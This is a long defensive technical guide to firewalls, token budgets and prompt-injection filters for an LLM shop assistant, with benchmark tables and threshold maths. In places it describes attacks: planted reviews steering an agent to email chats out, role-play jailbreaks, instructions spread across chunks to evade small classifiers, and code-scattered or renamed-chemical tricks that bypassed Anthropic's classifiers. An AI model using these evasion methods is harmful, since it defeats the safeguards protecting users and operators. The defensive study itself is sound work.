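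To score a complete streamed answer, a firewall has to hold it back until the model finishes, so the customer sees nothing in the meantime. If the firewall instead passes on each piece as it arrives, it cannot withdraw text already on the customer's screen when a later piece matches a rule. If an answer that should appear word by word arrives all at once, something between the server and the browser is probably holding it back. To find out what the firewall inspects, a tester can have the application stream a made-up word that a response rule should log, then repeat the test with the word split between two pieces. The tester can check a WebSocket the same way by sending a made-up word as a question.

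### Limits on tokens and cost

A rate limit counts requests, but model providers generally charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. A limit of sixty requests a minute allows one sender to use 30,000 tokens a minute, at 500 per request, and another to use 6 million, at 100,000 per request. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the first sender costs the shop 6 cents a minute, or about $86 a day, and the second costs $12 a minute, or more than $17,000 a day.

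A firewall can still keep much automated traffic away from the model. AWS notes that bots raise the cost of generative AI applications, and recommends placing its WAF where it can block them before the application calls the model. Molteni suggests limiting requests per network address or per API key, the code that identifies a program to a service. Both firms sell these controls, but a request that the firewall blocks does use no tokens. A network address doesn't reliably identify a person, because a whole office may share one and an attacker can rent thousands. The shop can also set limits per account and require a login for expensive features such as document uploads. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* describes a paid add-on that can base rate limits on its content filter's results, so an operator could slow down a sender whose messages repeatedly look like injections.

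The firewall cannot enforce a token budget by itself because most of the tokens never pass through it. A question about a kettle may be 20 tokens long, but the model might process 5,000 once the application has added its instructions, the tool descriptions and a dozen reviews. If the model then makes a tool call, it processes all of that again along with the result. Long conversations use even more tokens because the application resends the earlier exchanges with each new question. If every exchange adds 400 tokens, the fiftieth prompt contains about 20,000, and all fifty total about half a million. That conversation would cost the shop about a dollar, although the firewall would receive only fifty short requests from the customer.

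The application, or a gateway between it and the provider, therefore has to count the tokens in each finished prompt before sending it. It can then shorten or refuse any prompt that exceeds a maximum. It can also limit the length of the answer and the number of tool calls per question. Without a limit on tool calls, an agent that keeps retrying a failed lookup can run up charges for hours.

If the application counts tokens against a customer's daily budget only after each answer, a customer with almost none left can send fifty long requests at once, and all fifty will pass the check. The application should reserve the most tokens a request could use before calling the model, then return the unused part once the provider reports the actual usage. For example, if a customer has 10,000 tokens left and sends a 5,000-token prompt whose answer may run to 1,000, the application reserves 6,000. The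 remaining 4,000 are too few for a second request of the same size.

A daily spending cap for the whole application limits the damage an attacker with many accounts can do, but it also lets the attacker shut off the assistant for everyone by using up the budget. An alarm at half the daily amount gives the shop time to react, and a contact form can replace the assistant if the money runs out. The shop should also set a cap with the model provider, if the provider offers one, because the shop's own counter doesn't count requests a thief makes directly with a stolen provider key, like the keys LiteLLM's flaw exposed. Operators should track the cost per conversation as well as the total. If the cost per conversation rises while the number of requests stays level, either the prompts are getting longer or the model is calling its tools more often.

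## How content filters judge prompts and responses

A message can pass every check described so far and still ask the shop's assistant to ignore its instructions. Content filters can evaluate such requests. Some search for fixed phrases, while others have a second language model assess the entire conversation. The design determines what a filter can catch and how long the customer waits while it runs.

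### Phrase lists and small classifiers

The simplest filter compares a text with a list of phrases or patterns that often occur in attacks, and returns a match or no match. It works almost instantly, and an operator can see which phrase caused a block. Like a WAF signature, it fails when an attacker rewords the request. It is still useful as a stopgap, because a team that finds a new attack in its logs can quickly block that wording. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source set of filters from Meta to which developers can add their own patterns for this purpose.

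A small classifier learns from examples instead. Developers collect harmless texts and attacks, label them, and adjust a neural network until its scores match the labels. Prompt Guard 2, the classifier in LlamaFirewall, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Models that write answers usually have billions. Prompt Guard 2 is small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

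Suppose a customer politely asks the shop's assistant to pretend to be another assistant that has no rules. The classifier splits the sentence into tokens and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The classifier's neural network turns each number into a long list of values, then recalculates each list several times using the lists for the surrounding tokens. As a result, "rules" after "no" gets different values from "rules" in a question about returns. The network then combines the lists into one and uses it to compute two scores, one for "harmless" and one for "attack".

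If those totals are 0.5 and 2.5, the usual conversion to probabilities gives the attack a score of 0.88. The application blocks the message at a threshold of 0.5 but would let it through at 0.9. The question about the noisy kettle might get totals of 3 and −2, for a score below 0.01. These numbers are invented, but classifiers of this type generally follow the same steps. The classifier gives no reason for its score, so an operator investigating a false positive has only the text and the score to work with.

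Some filters average the scores of several neural networks. The filter in *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) uses three and blocks a text if the average exceeds 0.65. Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 average 0.7, so the filter blocks the text even though one network scored it below 0.65. The whole calculation takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Most of the team work for the company that built the filter, and they tested it on sets of only 50 and 200 texts.

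Prompt Guard 2 deliberately looks only for explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling a model to disregard its instructions. Its predecessor tried to detect any text that might divert a model from its purpose, but it produced too many false positives because it had no information about what each application was for. On Meta's private English-language test, with a threshold that blocked 1% of harmless prompts, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of attacks, the smaller one 88.7%, and the first Prompt Guard 21.2%. The review that asks shopping assistants to mention another brand uses no jailbreak technique, so Prompt Guard 2 may well let it through.

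Small classifiers are also limited in how much text they can inspect at a time, often to 512 tokens, according to Neves and colleagues. The shop's dozen kettle reviews could easily exceed that. A developer has to split longer text and score each part separately. An attacker can then spread an instruction thinly enough that no part scores highly, but the assistant's model still receives all of it. Neves and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which an attack of this kind got past the larger Prompt Guard 2 model every time.

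### Safety models and general models as judges

Larger safety models are language models that developers have trained further to classify text. They can return a label or an explanation as well as a score. Le, Goh and Tang (2026) describe two of them in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*. Qwen3Guard labels a text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies categories written by the application's developer and gives reasons for its verdict. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the shop could add a category for requests for other customers' details without training a model. Categories also let the application handle violations differently, for instance by refusing abuse but forwarding a threat to staff. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a similar arrangement, in which the company uses versions of its Claude models as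 classifiers for specific kinds of violation.

An operator can also use a general-purpose model as the judge. Le and colleagues at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, use one to protect public-service chatbots. They instruct the model to set aside any fictional, academic or programming frame, identify the core request and assign it to a category. For example, a blunt command to restore the previous version of a document counts as an ordinary instruction, while a request for detailed methods of causing harm counts as an attack, even if it is supposedly for a novel.

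The model next rates the possible harm, writes objections to its draft verdict, and gives a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. The application converts the verdict and its confidence to a score. An "attack" verdict scores 0.6 with low confidence and 1.0 with high confidence, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks every "attack" verdict and a threshold of 0.7 lets the low-confidence ones through.

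This kind of judge depends heavily on its written policy. Le and colleagues' policy permits a question about how to recognise phishing emails but flags a request to explain how phishing works, although many people ask this out of curiosity or caution.

They tested their judge on 929 prompts. The 770 harmless prompts came from real traffic and included commands that resemble attacks. An automated process using GPT-4o wrote and refined the other 159, which were attacks. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

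| Filter | Attacks caught, of 159 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 770 | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 25 | 37 | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI's small classifier | 63 | 133 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 86 | 74 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 117 | 15 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 138 | 30 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 146 | 37 | 2.02 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 125 | 3 | 4.04 |

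The general models did best, but the test favoured them. Le and colleagues wrote the judge's policy and assembled the prompts, and the policy explicitly allows the kind of harmless command they included to test for false alarms. Many of the attacks used false emergencies or fictional framing, which Prompt Guard 2 isn't designed to detect. The study's table also doesn't specify which version of Prompt Guard they ran. Prompt Guard's 25 catches therefore don't contradict Meta's 97.5%, but they show how much a detection rate depends on the test data. The times are only roughly comparable, because the first three filters ran on a laptop chip and gpt-oss-safeguard on an online service.

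The study's percentages for Amazon's filter are hard to believe. They imply that it caught 59 attacks and blocked 767 of the 770 harmless prompts, which would make it useless for any chatbot. If someone accidentally swapped the labels "attack" and "harmless", the filter actually caught 100 attacks and blocked only 3 harmless prompts. The study's claim to outperform Amazon's product needs an independent check.

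Le and colleagues also tried mixtures, which run several judges at once and take a weighted average of their scores. For example, if two judges have weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and the threshold is 0.8, scores of 0.6 and 1.0 average 0.84, so the mixture blocks the prompt. With the scores swapped, the average is 0.76 and the prompt passes. They measure success by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of blocked prompts that were attacks, and has a maximum of 1.

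GPT-5.1 alone reached 0.880, and the best mixture, which added GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.901. Only four of the ten pairs beat the better model in the pair. Two of the ten groups of three beat the best pair within them, and none of the five groups of four beat the best group of three within them. Letting a judge reason at length before it filled in the required form lowered F1 for every model tested. For most operators, a second or third judge is probably not worth the extra cost.

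A judge may also give different verdicts on the same text, even with its randomness setting at zero. Because it is a language model, an attacker can address instructions to it. A small classifier that only outputs a score has no instructions for an attacker to override, but an attacker can still search for wording that scores low.

### Filters that read the whole conversation

A customer might tell the shop's assistant that he is writing a novel about a swindler, chat about the plot for a while, and then ask for a convincing false refund claim. A filter may classify the last message as harmless if it doesn't have the earlier messages, which show that the subject is fraud. Le and colleagues therefore give their judge the entire conversation.

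LlamaFirewall includes a judge for agents, called AlignmentCheck. It receives the user's original request, the agent's steps so far, and the action the agent has just chosen, and judges whether that action serves the request. If a customer asks about a noisy kettle and the assistant, after reading a planted review, prepares to email the chat to an outside address, AlignmentCheck can flag the email without recognising the review as an attack. Meta leaves tool results out of AlignmentCheck's input so that instructions planted there can't reach it directly.

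LlamaFirewall's third main component, CodeShield, checks model-written code for security flaws by matching patterns and analysing the code without running it. A quick check of about 60 milliseconds settles 90% of cases, and the rest go to a slower check. In a hand-labelled sample, 96% of the code CodeShield flagged was insecure, and it found 79% of the insecure code.

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 agent tasks. They ran the filters step by step over recordings of ten models doing the tasks, once normally and once with an attacker's instruction in a tool result.

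| Filters | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck (with Llama 4 Maverick) | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Together, the filters stopped nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but they also prevented the agents from completing about a tenth of the tasks they would otherwise have finished. The filters could perform worse in live use. All the recordings used one type of injection, and an attacker can't adapt to a filter in a recording. Chennabasappa and colleagues also counted an attack as stopped if a filter flagged the recording at any point, even if the flag came too late to keep the agent from sending the email.

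AlignmentCheck also needs a capable model. On Meta's own benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick caught over 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless runs, while much smaller models had far more false positives. In one published example, two successive checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, and an agent that takes ten steps would need ten such checks.

Anthropic avoids part of this computation by using the model that has just answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude returns the type of harm, if any, a priority for human review, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

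Anthropic reports that, on Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. Because the comparison is with another classifier, it can't reveal harmful conversations that both missed. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the method only marks conversations for later investigation, and other filters do the blocking.

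### Checking the response

A harmless question can produce a harmful answer, for example when the assistant has read a planted review. A filter on the customer's message can't detect that, so the response needs its own check. The method of checking depends on the type of problem.

Patterns work well for personal data with a fixed format. The last digit of a payment card number depends on the others, so a filter can calculate whether a string of digits could be a card number and ignore most other long numbers. Names and postal addresses have no such format and usually require a trained classifier. Neither method identifies whose data it has found. If a customer asks where her kettle will be delivered, her own address is the correct answer. The application can mask any address in the response that doesn't match the logged-in account, but it should never give the model another customer's address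 in the first place.

To catch leaked instructions, the application can compare the response with its own system prompt and block long runs of identical words. It can also put a made-up word in the system prompt and block any response that contains that word. An attacker can get around both checks by asking for a summary or translation of the prompt, which is one more reason to keep passwords out of it.

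Forbidden content is harder to define. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which protect its models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rely on a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that allow college chemistry homework, for instance, but not the synthesis of chemical weapons. Anthropic generates training examples from these rules. The first version, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one filter for prompts and another for responses. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

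Testers then found two ways past the pair of filters. One was to scatter the parts of a forbidden question through a long piece of code and have the model put them together. The other was to have the model use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so that the response looked harmless by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with one that reads the response together with the prompt. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against the new filter, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old pair. The new filter cost 50% more to run.

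To reduce the computation needed, Cunningham and colleagues added a probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the protected model already computes as it writes. For each token, the probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results. They estimate that this takes about 377,000 calculations per token for one mid-sized open model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to stop a response.

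If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier checks the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. These scores can be negative, and zero corresponds to a probability of 50%. For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. If the exchange is harmless and the threshold for flagging it is 50%, the second classifier would have prevented a false positive.

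Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in a trial alongside normal operation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked for all eight test questions.

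Anthropic's resulting "detection rate" of 0.005 per thousand attempts is the rate at which testers found vulnerabilities, not the share of attacks the filter catches. The closest figure to that share comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, in which around 1.4% of attacks got past the best version of the probe. Anthropic produced all these results itself. Experts outside the bounty programme broke an earlier two-stage version with automated tools and a lot of effort, so the outcome depends partly on who does the testing.

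A filter can send a suspicious request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that does this with the biology questions it flags in Claude Fable 5. At launch, the classifier flagged almost all biology questions. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced diverted biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no rate.

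As with a firewall, the operator has to decide how much of a streamed response to hold back. At 50 tokens a second, a filter that waits for a complete 500-token response delays the first word by ten seconds. Cunningham and colleagues' system checks the text in batches as the model writes, and can stop the response partway through. This works reasonably well for long technical instructions, since the beginning alone may not be usable, but badly for a card number, which a customer can copy as soon as it appears.

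A compromise is to hold back the most recent 100 tokens or so, which delays the response by two seconds at the same speed and can let the filter check a whole address before the customer sees any of it. If the filter stops a response, the application should replace the partial text with a short message and keep the partial text out of the conversation history. Otherwise the customer can ask the model to continue where it stopped.

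### What content filters catch and what never reaches them

The request for the addresses of the last ten kettle buyers scored 0 under the CRS rules. A safety model or judge with a policy against sharing other customers' details can recognise it, and has a good chance of still recognising it if the customer asks where those buyers live or writes in Portuguese. No WAF signature could cover all these versions. Prompt Guard 2 would probably miss them too, because the request contains no jailbreak technique. Anyone choosing a filter therefore has to check what kinds of content it is designed to detect.

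A content filter can judge only the text it receives, so it would not have stopped the attacks on Langflow, LiteLLM and Lilli. When a thief uses a customer's stolen session cookie to ask "Where is my order?", the filter does receive the text, but it has no basis for blocking it because the customer would have written the same words. The response will then contain the address on the customer's account.

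Filtering can also add to the load from a flood of requests. If each judgment takes 1.5 seconds, four thousand harmless questions a minute would keep about a hundred judgments running at once, in addition to the work of generating the model's answers. The rate limit should therefore come before the filter.

Some harm is visible only across many conversations. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) explains that attackers can split an operation into requests that each look harmless, and cites an Anthropic report on a campaign against roughly 50 organisations in which several AI agents shared the work. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of a monitoring system that searches for such patterns. The conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). The system reports suspicious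 activity to the customer's security team, which reviews the flagged transcripts.

The shop could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If thirty accounts each report a broken kettle and ask for a refund, every message may be polite and believable. The fraud becomes clear only when someone compares the accounts and sees that all thirty sent the same photo.

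## Choosing a content filter and setting its threshold

Vendors often advertise the share of attacks that their filter catches. That figure means little by itself, because a filter that blocked every message would catch every attack. A buyer also needs to know how many harmless messages the filter blocks and what kind of text the vendor tested it on.

### Why most alarms can be false

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks, and its precision is the share of the prompts it blocks that are attacks. Unlike the detection rate and the false positive rate, precision depends on how common attacks are.

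Suppose an application receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter with a 95% detection rate catches 950 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Only 950 of its 10,940 alarms are real, so its precision is 8.7%. Catching every attack would raise precision to 9.1%. Keeping the detection rate at 95% but lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 49%, and the filter would block only 999 harmless prompts.

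Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of attacks than live traffic does, which makes a filter's precision look better. In the test by Le and colleagues, about 17% of all prompts were attacks, as were 82% of the prompts that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite flagged. With one attack per thousand prompts, its precision would be about 2%, and GPT-5.1's would drop from 98% to 17%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less informative. With one attack per thousand prompts, a filter that never blocks anything is 99.9% accurate.

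### What to do with an alarm

Whether an application can tolerate 9,990 false alarms a day depends on what it does with the flagged prompts. If it blocks them, it turns away thousands of customers who did nothing wrong. Blocking makes sense when the false positive rate is very low or a successful attack would do serious damage.

The application can also let the prompt through and flag it for review. If a reviewer needs a minute per alarm, 10,940 alarms take 182 hours, which is a day's work for about 23 people working eight hours each. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, four people could handle the reviews. Flagging doesn't stop the attack, so it suits attacks whose effects staff can reverse later, such as a suspicious refund request that hasn't been paid yet.

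A third option is to ask the user to confirm an action before the assistant takes it. If a planted review leads the shop's assistant to prepare an email to an outside address, the application can show the customer that address and ask whether to send the email. If the alarm is false, the customer only has to click once to approve. This only works if the user isn't the attacker, and people who see such requests all day may start to approve them without reading.

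An application can combine these responses, for example by blocking above a score of 0.95 and asking for confirmation between 0.7 and 0.95. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) recommends choosing a filter for its intended use, since one that is good enough for monitoring may block far too much.

Before lowering a threshold, an operator should compare the extra attacks stopped with the extra harmless prompts blocked. If the change would stop 20 more attacks a day and block 5,000 more harmless prompts, it is justified only if stopping one attack is worth wrongly refusing 250 harmless prompts. That may be true for an assistant that can transfer money, but probably not for one that only answers product questions.

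### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

A classifier may learn to react to words such as "override" regardless of context, as a keyword filter would. A customer who asks "Can I override the kettle's automatic shut-off?" could then get a refusal.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test for this problem called NotInject. They looked for words that are much more common in collections of attacks than in harmless text, then had a language model and three people with security expertise narrow the list to 113. GPT-4o mini wrote 339 harmless prompts containing one, two or three of these words, and the researchers checked the prompts by hand. They also tested the filters on other harmless prompts and on attacks.

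| Filter | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts passed | Other harmless prompts passed | Attacks caught | Milliseconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (2024 version) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% | 15 |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% | 16 |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% | 710 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% | 787 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% | 7,907 |
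| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 15 |

Meta's first Prompt Guard had the highest detection rate, but it let through only 3 of the 339 harmless prompts that look suspicious. Meta's Llama Guard 3 safety model let through all but one of them, but it missed most of the attacks.

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own classifier. To find its biases, they gave an early version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged was a false positive. They had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless texts using such tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it let through rose from 64% to 87%, and its detection rate rose slightly.

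*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, renames the InjecGuard classifier and claims a 30.4% improvement over the best existing model. The first version's 30.8% figure was a relative improvement in average accuracy over the best open-source competitor. GPT-4o did slightly better than InjecGuard, and the commercial Lakera Guard was only about six percentage points behind.

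InjecGuard also blocked 14% of the other harmless prompts. At that rate, it would block about 142,000 of the 999,000 harmless prompts in the example above. Real customers may write less suspicious prompts than those in benchmarks, but an operator would have to confirm that before using InjecGuard to block anything.

Larger safety models can have a similar weakness. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, fed several filters a prompt a little at a time and recorded how their scores changed. In one example, the verdict depended largely on the phrase "credit card details", and moving that phrase within the prompt could reverse it.

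### How results change with the test data

Akinrele and Gowda trained several detectors on 694 prompts from three public datasets, then tested them on other prompts from the same datasets and on three unfamiliar collections. The first collection combines requests for harmful content from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary instructions. The second combines 339 injections with the 339 harmless prompts from NotInject. The third, Qualifire, contains 3,986 prompts, half of them attacks.

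The simplest detector counts words and pairs of words. Another converts each prompt to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Small classifiers use neural networks such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a toolkit for scanning prompts and responses, but did not train it on their data. Its injection scanner ran ProtectAI's classifier.

The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught at a false positive rate of 5%. For the detectors the researchers trained themselves, the figures are averages over three training runs.

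| Detector | Familiar datasets | HarmBench and ordinary instructions | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 62% | 28% | 54% | 15% |
| Meaning as numbers | 71% | 41% | 10% | 24% |
| RoBERTa | 96% | 58% | 35% | 31% |
| DeBERTa | 94% | 52% | 60% | 29% |
| LLM Guard | 27% | 21% | 0.3% | 33% |

LLM Guard did best on Qualifire but caught only one of the 339 injections in the test with NotInject. Li and Liu's results suggest why. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 43% of the NotInject prompts in their test, so lowering its false positive rate to 5% requires a threshold so high that almost every attack scores below it. The HarmBench result counts less against LLM Guard, since an injection scanner isn't meant to catch plain requests for harmful content.

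An apparent improvement can also make a filter worse. When Akinrele and Gowda gave the word counter extra indicators for typical attack phrases, its detection rate on familiar data rose by about one percentage point. In the test with NotInject, it fell from 54% to 5%, presumably because harmless prompts triggered the same indicators.

Detection falls further at stricter settings. At a false positive rate of 1%, DeBERTa caught 74% of attacks in the familiar datasets and 10% in Qualifire. These results may be optimistic, because Akinrele and Gowda used the test data itself to set the thresholds for 1% and 5% false positives, whereas an operator has to set a threshold before seeing the prompts it will filter. Some of the figures are also imprecise. The familiar test set has only 40 harmless prompts, so a limit of 1% allows no false positives. In the test with NotInject, DeBERTa's detection rate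 at 5% false positives had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across training runs.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) looks at why filters do so well on familiar data. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, gathered about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained probes on the internal activations of open models. He measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

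The probe for Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the combined AUC was 0.912. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Three other models lost between 8 and 16.5 points.

Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can get the right answer by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Removing the most suspicious features barely changed the results, so Fomin doesn't claim that this shortcut explains the whole gap. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap.

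The loss varied a lot between datasets. Accuracy on one collection of injections fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, but on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. On harmless emails from the energy company Enron, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so false positives rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A firm that uses an untested filter on its staff's email could therefore block about one in six harmless messages.

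Fomin also compared existing filters by type of attack.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Attempts to extract a password caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
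| Deepset's classifier | 99.8% | 96.6% | Over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |

Deepset's classifier caught nearly every attack because it blocked nearly all prompts, including harmless ones. Prompt Guard 2 caught about half of the jailbreaks, whereas it caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's own test. The perfect scores for password extraction may also be misleading. Every prompt in that test included the same developer instruction never to reveal a password, and the filters may have reacted to that instruction rather than to the user's message.

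A single detection rate for all attacks would hide most of these differences. The column for indirect injections matters most for the shop because its assistant reads reviews written by strangers. The three filters with an acceptable false positive rate each catch less than 40% of these injections.

### Testing filters on the application's own traffic

An operator can get more relevant figures from the application's own traffic. The operator first takes a random sample of the texts the model receives, including those that an existing filter let through, because these include the attacks it missed. Two people then label each text as harmless or an attack without seeing any filter's score. If they often disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and no filter can apply it consistently. The sample will contain customers' names and addresses, so it needs the same protection as the firewall's logs.

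Next, the operator decides how many wrongful refusals are tolerable. If the shop receives 20,000 messages a day and can accept 20 wrongful refusals, the limit is 0.1%. Assuming errors are independent, a customer who sends twenty messages has about a 2% chance of at least one wrongful refusal at that rate, and about an 18% chance if the rate is 1%.

The operator can then set the threshold by counting false positives. With 10,000 harmless messages, a limit of 0.1% allows ten, so the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, and the filter flags only messages that score above it. The operator should check the result on a second sample, because the threshold may fit chance features of the first. The score is a poor guide to the probability of an attack, since 0.9 rarely means a 90% chance. In tests by Lek and colleagues, Qwen3Guard's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 14 percentage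 points on average. Some judges also return only a few possible scores, so no threshold may give exactly the rate the operator wants.

Measuring a low false positive rate takes a large sample. A filter has to pass about 3,000 harmless messages without a mistake before an operator can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. GPT-5.1's 3 false positives in 770 prompts are consistent with any true rate from about 0.1% to 1.1%. In the example of a million prompts a day, that range means roughly 1,000 to 11,000 mistaken refusals daily.

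After fixing the threshold, the operator measures how many attacks score above it. A random sample of 10,000 messages may contain only ten attacks, and catching nine of them is consistent with a true detection rate between 56% and almost 100%, so the operator has to add attacks from logs, testers and public collections. If the filter catches 190 of 200, the range narrows to between 91% and 98%. Results on public collections may overstate the detection rate of a filter trained on them, so the operator should report those results separately. To calculate precision, the operator should use the share of attacks in the original random sample, not in the enlarged one.

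Attackers who adapt to a filter do better than fixed test sets suggest.

The operator should then repeat the measurements for each language, range of input lengths and source of text. If 2% of the shop's customers write in Portuguese, a sample of 10,000 messages contains about 200 in Portuguese, too few to reveal a moderately high false positive rate. The shop would have to collect more of them separately.

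Short prompts give a filter little text to classify. DeBERTa, the best detector for such prompts in Akinrele and Gowda's study, caught only 29% of short attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Long texts cause false positives when the application splits them for a small classifier. If each part has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a document split into ten parts has about a 1% chance.

The best threshold also depends on the source of the text. In Fomin's tests, it ranged from 0.01 for one dataset to 0.73 for another with the same probe. The shop's application knows whether a text is a customer's message or a product review, so it can use a separate threshold for each. It can also respond differently to each, for instance by leaving a suspicious review out of the prompt and answering from the other eleven. A false positive then does the customer little harm, so the shop can set a lower threshold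 for reviews than for chat messages.

A random sample may contain few harmless messages with suspicious words, so the operator should write some that fit the application. *CAPTURE* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to write such prompts for six subject areas, with trigger words from NotInject. The shop's set might include messages from customers who want to cancel a previous order, bypass a kettle's water filter or ignore an earlier email. Someone has to check any generated messages by hand, since a language model may write a real attack by mistake.

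After this, the filter should run for a few weeks without blocking anything, as a new firewall rule would. The operator also needs to repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the filter or someone edits a judge's instructions. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four sets of instructions for detecting indirect injections. Its detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%. The detection rate was highest when the model was instructed to act as a security analyst, but it then also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

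### Delay and cost per request

Two filters with similar error rates may differ greatly in speed and price. InjecGuard and GPT-4o had similar average accuracy in Li and Liu's test, but InjecGuard took 15 milliseconds per prompt and GPT-4o took almost eight seconds. Le and colleagues' faster judges needed a second and a half, which users would still notice in a chat.

An operator should measure delay with texts of realistic length and at the busiest time of day. The time within which 99% of requests finish is more useful than the average, which can hide occasional long delays. If a judge normally takes one second but takes ten for one message in fifty, its average is below 1.2 seconds, yet a customer who sends twenty messages has about a one in three chance of at least one ten-second wait.

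The application can hide some of the delay by running the filter on the prompt while the model writes its answer. It then has to hold back the answer and any tool calls until the prompt passes the filter. The shop still pays for answers to blocked prompts, which it never shows.

The cost of a judge depends mostly on the length of its instructions. Suppose the judge processes 1,400 tokens of policy and 100 tokens of message for each prompt. At the illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, ignoring output tokens, each verdict costs $0.003, so a million prompts a day would cost $3,000. A small classifier doesn't process a policy with each prompt. At 16 milliseconds per prompt, one copy running continuously could handle more than five million prompts a day.

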